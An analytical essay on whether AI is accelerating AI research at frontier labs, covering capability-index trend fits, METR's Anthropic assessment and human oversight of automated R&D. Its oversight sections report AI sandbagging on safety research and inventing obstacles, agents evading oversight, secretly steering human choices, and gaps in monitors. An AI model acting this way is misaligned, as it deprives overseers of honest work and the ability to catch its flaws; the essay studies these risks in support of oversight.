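A more direct way to measure the pace of development is to score successive models on one capabilities index. An analyst fits a straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose 10 points a year before the date and 15 a year afterwards, the acceleration is 1.5. This method doesn't require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. But other things a lab does, such as hiring people and buying chips, also affect the slope, so finding the cause of a change takes a separate investigation.

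### How an index merges benchmarks

Any one benchmark is informative for only a few generations of models. At first almost every model fails it, and later almost every model passes. A capabilities index gets around this by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for an index of mathematics tests. Each model has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *b*, and a third number, *a*, describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

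chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A program searches for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. This puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, the same as on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

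The formula shows why an index becomes unreliable once models have nearly mastered its tests. If *a* is 1, going from 97% to 99% correct takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 75%. On a 100-question test, the gain from 97% to 99% is two answers, so two errors in the answer key could hide it.

A point on the index has no natural meaning, but a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizons, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on LessWrong. So a constant slope already means fast progress, and if the slope doubles, time horizons double twice as often.

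### Choosing the models and the date

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores for Anthropic's public models, and the rate of improvement calculated from them depends heavily on which start and end points the analyst chooses.

| Model | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed by definition |
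| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.1 | 129.0 to 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 138.1 to 143.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.1 | 139.8 to 145.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 146.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.4 | 143.1 to 148.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

From Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, the score rose by almost 20 points in 19 months, or 12.5 points a year. The pace was about 15 points a year until February 2025 and only 8 a year over the next seven months. If later models gained 20 points a year, they would be improving 1.6 times as fast as over the whole 19 months, 1.3 times as fast as in the first year, and 2.5 times as fast as in the slow seven months. An analyst who picks the break date after seeing the scores can easily pick one that follows a slow stretch, which makes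 the acceleration look larger.

A one-time jump can also look like a lasting change in the pace of improvement. For example, a lab might gain 15 points a year, train one unusually large model that adds an extra 8, and then go back to gaining 15 a year. It gains 23 points in the year of the jump, about 1.5 times its usual pace. Averaged over that year and the next, the gain is 19 points a year, about 1.3 times the usual pace. Researchers need results from models made well after the jump to tell whether the pace itself has changed.

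In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for trend breaks in four measures of capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the scores of later models, and compared the errors, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact rate. Its broad conclusions held whether it counted only record-setting models or all the main releases, and when it corrected for labs releasing models more often.

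The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and labs have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress may have sped up less in other areas. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it may have missed an acceleration.

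Epoch AI dates the acceleration on the public index to April 2024, after which the best score rose 90% faster than in the two years before. Coding agents can't have contributed much, since Claude Code only appeared, as a preview, in February 2025. Evidently, a new way of training can nearly double the rate of improvement without AI doing much of the research. Using 2024 and 2025 as the baseline also means comparing today's pace with one that was already fast.

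### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR checked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

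The team had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and it knew when each model became available to most of the company's staff. Those dates are better than release dates for this purpose because a model can help with research long before customers see it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR analyzed Anthropic's records and ran no new tests.

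METR placed the break in the trend at October 2025. It compared the slope of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, after that date with the slope since March 2024.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

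Anthropic's models gained about 29 points a year after the break in the trend, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. That is roughly double the implied rate before the break, about 15 points a year.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in the individual scores and not the choice of which models go into the fit. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so METR's judgement of "about 2" must rest partly on evidence other than the index. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with that judgement.

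News coverage was less precise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and its baseline is an average over about 19 months. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, as are METR's own tests.

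The new model family, Mythos, complicates the fit. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, considers whether Anthropic used more computing power on it than the trend predicts. Leaked information described a new class of models larger than the company's Opus models. If size explains the jump, progress could return to a slower pace with later models. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks, which would make its version of the index higher than Epoch AI's.

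The unreleased models help settle whether progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support the view that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer works when the internal models are included, and the estimate rises to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

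There may still have been a jump as well as a steeper slope. When dprkay had a Claude model redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect later models raised this to 1.69. Both versions fit the points well, and dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That seems at least as believable as a sudden doubling in October 2025, when even Opus 4.5 had not yet been released. If dprkay is right, the average for the year understates the current pace. But dprkay also says the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

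At least METR did not set out to find a large number. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause by October 2026.

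If METR is right about the acceleration, the interviews suggest that it comes mostly from people trying more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

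METR also looked at the other inputs and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could have grown a great deal in 2026 without steepening the trend, because growth at the usual rate was already part of the earlier slope. Likewise, if the research staff doubles every year, the slopes before and after the break both include the benefit, so hiring can explain the break only if it sped up or if the new people were unusually good.

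Hiring is harder to rule out than compute. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

On the simplest reading, the 80% applies to the extra speed. An acceleration of 1.9 is the old pace plus an extra 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before:

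1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This assumes that the contributions of AI and of everything else can be added, which is doubtful. Suppose that AI alone makes progress 1.5 times as fast, that better hiring alone makes it 1.27 times as fast, and that the two effects multiply to 1.9. Without the hiring, AI raises the pace from 1 to 1.5, which is 55% of the total gain. If the better hiring is already in place, AI raises the pace from 1.27 to 1.9, which is 70% of the gain. Both percentages are valid, because AI's share depends on which change is counted first. The calculation also combines a judgement about October 2026 with a slope that covers a whole year, including months when METR thinks AI mattered less.

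A more serious objection concerns computing power for experiments, which METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because ideas are worth little until somebody tests them. Tadepalli uses a production function with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then drops from 80% to 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

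| Overall acceleration | From AI alone, if its share is 80% | From AI alone, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Tadepalli reasons from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which may not be what it did. To give experiments more chips, a company short of them would have to train smaller models or serve fewer customers. If research compute grew less than researchers' productivity, AI's share lies between the two columns. The share also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because agents had made experiments easy to set up, the agents caused the extra progress in one sense, even though the chips were also necessary. For a forecast, it is safer to separate the effect of agents from the effect of chips, since a lab can run out of chips while its agents are still getting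 better.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction and asks how much faster researchers must be for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and only the work on methods has sped up, the contribution from methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 to double the total from 1 to 2, so methods must improve three times as fast. If larger training runs supplied only a third of the progress, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast.

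Better methods depend on labour and experiments. If the two are weighted equally and experiments get no extra computing power, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average.

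The figures of 10 and 12 are close, but both are uncertain. The 12 comes from a poll in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and people have misjudged their own speed-up before. The required figure of 10 is just as uncertain. If the acceleration is 1.4 and training compute supplied half of the earlier progress, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and labour needs to rise about threefold. If researchers also got more chips, labour has to rise even less. So an acceleration of 1.9 doesn't establish that researchers are ten times as productive, and a poll result of 12 adds little support for the 1.9.

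### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to check the 80%. For example, an estimate of algorithmic progress could separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and the details about bottlenecks are relevant to how long the acceleration can last.

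Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. This argument is reasonable for hiding a training method but weaker for hiding a total, such as the growth in research compute, which competitors could not easily use to build a better model. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

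The full evidence would probably not have settled everything. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. But it noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

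Anthropic's public report of August 2026 left out how close the company's estimate was to a threshold in its safety policy. It said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

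Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR, which was going to do the check, had not yet reached a conclusion. In September, Anthropic had proposed tracking this split as one of three measures, but readers still have to rely on the company's own account of it.

### Why other labs might show less

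Adding other developers' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Epoch AI's scores support a related explanation, which METR also raised, that Anthropic went through a slow stretch before late 2025. Between April 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI's best public score rose from 127.3 to 150.3, or 15.4 points a year, compared with 12.5 for Anthropic over nearly the same period. If Anthropic's earlier pace had matched OpenAI's, its acceleration would have been smaller:

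1.9 × 12.5 / 15.4 ≈ 1.5

That is close to the 1.4 for all developers. The calculation is crude because it draws each line through only two models and applies the result to a different version of the index. But it suggests that a good part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 comes from Anthropic catching up.

Besides a capabilities index, OpenAI's November report includes a count of experiments, which helps check the claim that AI lets researchers try more ideas. According to one outside reading of the chart, the count per researcher had almost levelled off after August's record. This could mean that OpenAI's researchers had run short of chips. They may also have moved to larger experiments, which the count wouldn't show because it treats a one-hour test the same as a week on a thousand chips. In either case, the models could still be improving faster, so a flat count is poor evidence against an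 acceleration.

The public index allows a rougher but more relevant comparison. In early October 2025, OpenAI's best model was about 4 points ahead of Anthropic's. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied, so Anthropic gained only about 4 points on OpenAI in 13 months. If Anthropic's pace on this index doubled from 12.5 to 25 points a year, it would have gained about 27 points over those 13 months, and OpenAI about 23. OpenAI's pace would then have been about 21 points a year, or 1.4 times its earlier rate. The tie would be hard to reconcile with a doubling at Anthropic and no acceleration at OpenAI.

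The trend in the best score from any company on a capabilities index can speed up even if no company does, because a lab that has always improved faster can take the lead. Todd describes the same effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth drifted towards tenfold without either company speeding up. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for questions about one lab, even though it rests on fewer models.

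Google DeepMind looks like the exception. Press coverage described an audit there in October 2026 as finding no measurable speed-up. A result like that is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because DeepMind may have had a smaller effect to find. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google's lab gains much less from AI than Anthropic does, because its models are substantially worse at coding and agent work and its organisation probably makes less use of them. (The essay adds that this would be wrong if most of the lab's people are really using Anthropic's models.)

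Small accelerations are also very hard to detect. The same essay describes a case where engineering goes 1.6 times as fast but overall progress goes only about 1.15 times as fast. If an estimate of 1.15 had the same relative uncertainty as METR's 1.9, its interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.7. An auditor could therefore correctly report no measurable speed-up even if the lab were moving noticeably faster than before.

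Problems elsewhere in a company could also hide a speed-up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's list in November 2025, but by the following July its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). If a new model scores 10 points higher than the last one, the pace of improvement is 20 points a year if it arrives after six months and 10 if it arrives after twelve, however quickly each researcher worked. An auditor who knew when staff first got to use each model, as METR did at Anthropic, could at least tell a late release from slow research.

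## Checking whether people still oversee development

A lab can improve its models faster while its people understand less about how it does so. In their March paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the amount of oversight the research needs minus the amount people achieve. Automation can affect both amounts. Agents that write code can free researchers to do more checking, and they leave fuller logs than a person would. But they produce far more work to check, and researchers who have stopped writing code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Heavy automation therefore doesn't by itself mean that people have lost control, and the hours agents save improve oversight only if people use them for it.

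### Three things a lab can hand over

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separate three things that a lab can hand to AI: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do or approve. They call the process "handoff" and consider it complete only when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the research. A lab can hand over the three at different rates. For example, an agent might write all the code for an experiment that a person planned and will check, while elsewhere in the same lab a model is the only reviewer of code that a person wrote.

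| Function | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Large parts of most tasks, and nearly all the code | Direct most tasks closely |
| Review | Reads agents' activity, flags some of it, and checks code changes | Read a few of the flagged records and review code |
| Decisions | Proposes and designs experiments within a project | Set priorities; approve large training runs and releases |

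The paper describes the labs as close to handing over the work completely, but people still closely directed most of the work in August, as measured by Anthropic's automation levels.

### How much people read

Anthropic and OpenAI both use monitors, automated systems that read what agents do and flag activity that may be harmful. People then review a small share of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues worked out that share for Anthropic from figures the company has published. Its monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts (records of what an agent did), or about 100,000 a week. After automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50.

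100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week
100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week
50 / 50 million = 0.0001%
50 / 100 million = 0.00005%

People therefore read at most about one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts, and about one in 2,000 of those that a monitor flagged. The paper infers from a March report that OpenAI sent 0.001% to 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions to people for review. OpenAI's figure is older and counts sessions sent for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read, so comparing them doesn't show which company is more careful.

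No company could have people read every transcript. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per transcript, they can read 120 in a 40-hour week. Reading 50 million a week would then take more than 400,000 reviewers, and reading only the flagged ones would take more than 800. But ten reviewers could read 1,200 a week, 24 times as many as now. Volume therefore doesn't explain why people read only 50, and Anthropic has evidently decided to rely on its filters.

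People don't always need to read most of what agents write. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody needs to read them all, because a computer program checked the proof. Most AI R&D has no such checker. A program can confirm that training code runs, but not that an agent chose a sensible experiment or described the result fairly.

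The 0.0001% figure also leaves out most of the occasions on which people at Anthropic see agents' work. It covers safety monitoring on the company's most-used internal platform, and doesn't count an engineer correcting an agent's answer or a colleague reviewing the resulting code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of code changes separately, among the measures that can block something before it happens, whereas the monitoring behind the 0.0001% takes place afterwards.

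The rate shows how much this check depends on the monitors. People read only the transcripts a monitor has flagged, so they can recognise false alarms but don't see what it missed. Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious attempt at sabotage. There would be 50 to 100 of those a week, and if the monitor missed them, reading 50 transcripts picked at random would almost never find one.

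Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's claim of near-complete coverage applies to only that one platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its most advanced models in "most" settings. A monitor built from a similar model may share the blind spots of the agents it watches. Monitors rely on an agent's actions and its written reasoning about what to do next, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in pre-release tests that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Agents do sometimes avoid oversight in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases in around 2% of 8,600 coding sessions, which came from a public dataset and one research group's own work.

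### Reviewing the code

Code review gives people a better chance to stop a mistake because it happens before a change joins the shared codebase. To see what Claude's reviews add to human reviews, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that an AI review of every change would have caught about a third of these bugs before they reached the live service. Engineers had let all of them through, so this is good evidence that a model can catch errors that skilled people miss.

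The study is weaker evidence about model building because the bugs it examined had caused failures that people noticed, whereas a fault in training code may only make the next model slightly worse, and nobody may ever trace the cause. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless changes the tool would have flagged, and busy engineers may start to ignore it if there are too many false alarms.

The benefit of AI review also depends on people checking as carefully as before. Suppose human reviewers catch 90 of every 100 bugs and Claude catches a third of the rest, so the number that get through falls from 10 to about 7. If the reviewers relax because Claude has already checked, and catch only 80, about 13 get through, which is worse than having no AI review.

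In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic warned that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" and may rely on the model for tasks that affect the integrity of tests. The warning gives no frequency, but a company has little reason to volunteer such a problem unless it has seen signs of it. The pressure on reviewers has also grown since February. By the third quarter, each engineer was merging more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the 2024 figure was 100 lines and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one engineer's daily output would take a colleague over 11 hours to review.

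Anthropic also tracks how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude, and that rate has been falling for a year. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the work has improved, which is probably most of the explanation, but corrections would also become rarer if people had stopped looking closely. The same weakness affects the company's success rate for coding sessions, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months on the most open-ended tasks, to 76% in May. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, so a session with a mistake that both the user and the judge missed would still count.

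A count of approvals also doesn't measure whether people understand what they approve. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person describing bad days, but it is the kind of remark one would expect if people were approving work they didn't fully understand.

### How a flaw could reach the next model

If a lab hands both the work and its review to a flawed model, the model could pass its flaws to its successor, even without any bad intent. For example, if a model overrates confident answers, the training examples it writes will sound too sure, its grading will reward confidence over accuracy, and the program it writes to score a training task may accept confident wrong answers. If the lab then asks the same model to test the finished successor and summarise the results, it will miss the successor's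 overconfidence.

A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, could do this on purpose and could also sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the flaws of the one that built it and is more capable of acting on them. Anthropic's report on AI building itself describes a similar possibility, in which today's rare misalignment grows "more frequent but less understood" from one model to the next.

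Whether flaws build up or die out depends on how strongly they carry over. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and that each successor does so *k* times as often as the model before it. After five generations, the rate is

*k*⁵ per 1,000 tasks

That is 7.6 per 1,000 if *k* is 1.5, but only 0.17 per 1,000 if *k* is 0.7. Labs lower *k* whenever they find and correct a flaw before using a model to build the next one. Handing more of the review to models could raise *k*. Pistillo and colleagues don't estimate anything like *k*, and they label their diagram of the cycle "illustrative", so the paper makes the danger plausible but doesn't show that it is happening.

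Testing lowers *k* only if the tester doesn't share the flaw. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1%. If one model does both checks and overlooks the same flaws each time, the checks together still miss 10%. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that such overlap occurs.

Standard alignment tests can miss a misaligned model. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained one, known as "Hacker-Opus". According to Pistillo and colleagues, the usual tests could not distinguish it from the company's production models. A lab that relied only on those tests could unknowingly use a misaligned model to help build its successor.

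The clearest documented case of a model doing poor safety work comes from OpenAI. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, last updated on 4 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap.

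The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. But after a refusal, the researcher knows to find another way, whereas a score of 10% on hard work looks like an honest failure. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

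This undermines the assumption that an agent puts the same effort into safety work as into everything else, although it doesn't show a model corrupting its successor, and only some safety research tasks raise ethical doubts. It is also a reason to keep people involved, since staff noticed behaviour that the monitors mostly missed.

AI can also add to safety work. Human staff could not review 50 million transcripts a week, so without AI monitors most of that activity would get no safety review. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can watch an agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with employees. The agents in Anthropic's August study also beat experienced researchers at reducing misbehaviour in small models, though only misbehaviour that was easy to measure. Chan and colleagues expect safety to be harder to speed up than capability because it is hard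 to measure whether a safety method has worked on a model that hides its misbehaviour.

Anthropic's safety case relies more on its models being aligned than on its safeguards limiting the harm if they aren't. In its August report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that the models had severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so a model is already reviewing safety arguments about models like itself.

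### Who makes the decisions

The main reply to these worries is that people still make the most consequential decisions. They set research priorities at both companies, and a model can't start a large training run or release its successor on its own authority. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior staff make those decisions. At this stage, they can still find a flaw that every other check missed.

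The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* goes further than the rest of the paper. It claims that companies are "increasingly" handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, and it bases this on the rapid rise in the work that Claude leads. But people approve the results of that work, and a task that Claude leads may be as small as finding a bug. Later in the paper, Pistillo and colleagues call decision-making the least advanced of the three kinds of handoff and say that people still make the consequential go-or-stop decisions, which fits the evidence better than the summary's claim.

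Agents do decide more of the smaller questions, such as which experiment to run next within a project. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

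The researchers had chosen badly in all of those cases, so the test favoured the models. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20%. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat the researcher 42% of the time. Such a model is useful as a second opinion when work has stalled, but replacing the researcher's choices with the model's would make the research worse. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests this could change.

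People can also keep the right to decide while losing most of their influence over the outcome. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who approves whatever option the staff prepare has only formal authority. Because agents increasingly gather the evidence and draft the options, a research lead could end up in the same position.

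Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant had an AI agent that secretly favoured one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. If that was half the time, the agents reversed 36 of every 50 choices that would have gone the other way. If it was 80%, they reversed 6 of every 20. The trial concerned judgement calls in research, where the options may be close and a person loses little by following advice. A wrong decision to release a model can be severe and hard to reverse, and several people usually examine it. The result is a good reason to ask how those people reach their own view, but it doesn't show that they approve releases without one.

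### Planting known flaws

A lab can't count the real flaws that everyone missed, so Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting known flaws throughout agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Other industries already do this. American airport security adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-ray screens its staff watch, and medical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know. The idea is sound, though Apollo, which proposes it, runs tests of this kind and would presumably benefit if they became standard.

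The test has to cover the whole route from an agent's action to a person's decision. An invented example shows why. A lab plants 200 transcripts that each contain a harmful action:

| Step | Planted flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Lab plants the flaws | 200 |
| Monitor flags the transcript | 180 |
| Filters pass it on to a person | 90 |
| Person recognises the problem | 72 |

The lab could truthfully say that its monitor catches 90% of attacks. But people recognise only 72 of the 200, so nobody acts on the other 128 (64%).

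AI companies currently disclose how well their monitors flag transcripts, but not what human reviewers do with them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted transcripts but not how many of those reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is reassuring only if employees notice subtle problems, since a monitor that catches only obvious problems could still match employees who do the same. GovAI also wants companies to report how many planted transcripts reviewers escalate, out of those that reach them.

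Apollo has tested two systems that approve agents' actions in place of a person, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by planting failures in real records of agents' work. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

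Even a good score could overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual. The planted flaws also have to resemble what a misaligned model would do, and nobody can be sure what that is. Chan and colleagues point out that a test in which people tell a model to commit sabotage measures whether the lab would notice, but not whether its models would ever try. The number of planted flaws also matters. If a lab plants 200 and catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of catching all 200.

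Speed matters as well as accuracy, because an agent can keep working until somebody stops it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the time from an action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but ending the run took another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. A sudden surge in flags would strain this system. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear, although a company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency.

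The same method can test decisions. A lab would give senior staff some deliberately flawed proposals from agents, such as a plan to scale up an experiment when its results don't justify doing so, and count how many they reject. This would show more directly than the 86% trial whether the people who approve large runs and releases form their own judgement. But it is hard to do well, because such decisions are rare and an executive who finds one planted proposal will be suspicious of the next.

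Pistillo and colleagues' other proposals don't require deception. Under one, each company would list the decisions it reserves for people and report any that an agent made anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Epoch AI's list of research tasks doesn't settle which decisions to reserve, because it includes decisions such as whether to scale up a project but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Under another proposal, companies would report any line of research in which AI leads every task, since an average across projects would not show them.

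The last proposal is to report how much computing power agents can assign to experiments without human approval. This may be the most practical measure, because a company already has to track who uses its chips. An agent that may choose its own research questions but has only a few chips can't do much to the next model. If it can also start large training runs, a person who reads about them a week later can no longer decide whether they should happen.

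## Company thresholds, disclosure rules and outside inspection

The largest AI companies have voluntary policies that set out what they will do once AI speeds up their research enough to be dangerous. Each company normally decides for itself whether its models have reached a threshold. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some disclosure of risks, but none limits how much of its research a company may automate.

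### Anthropic's threshold

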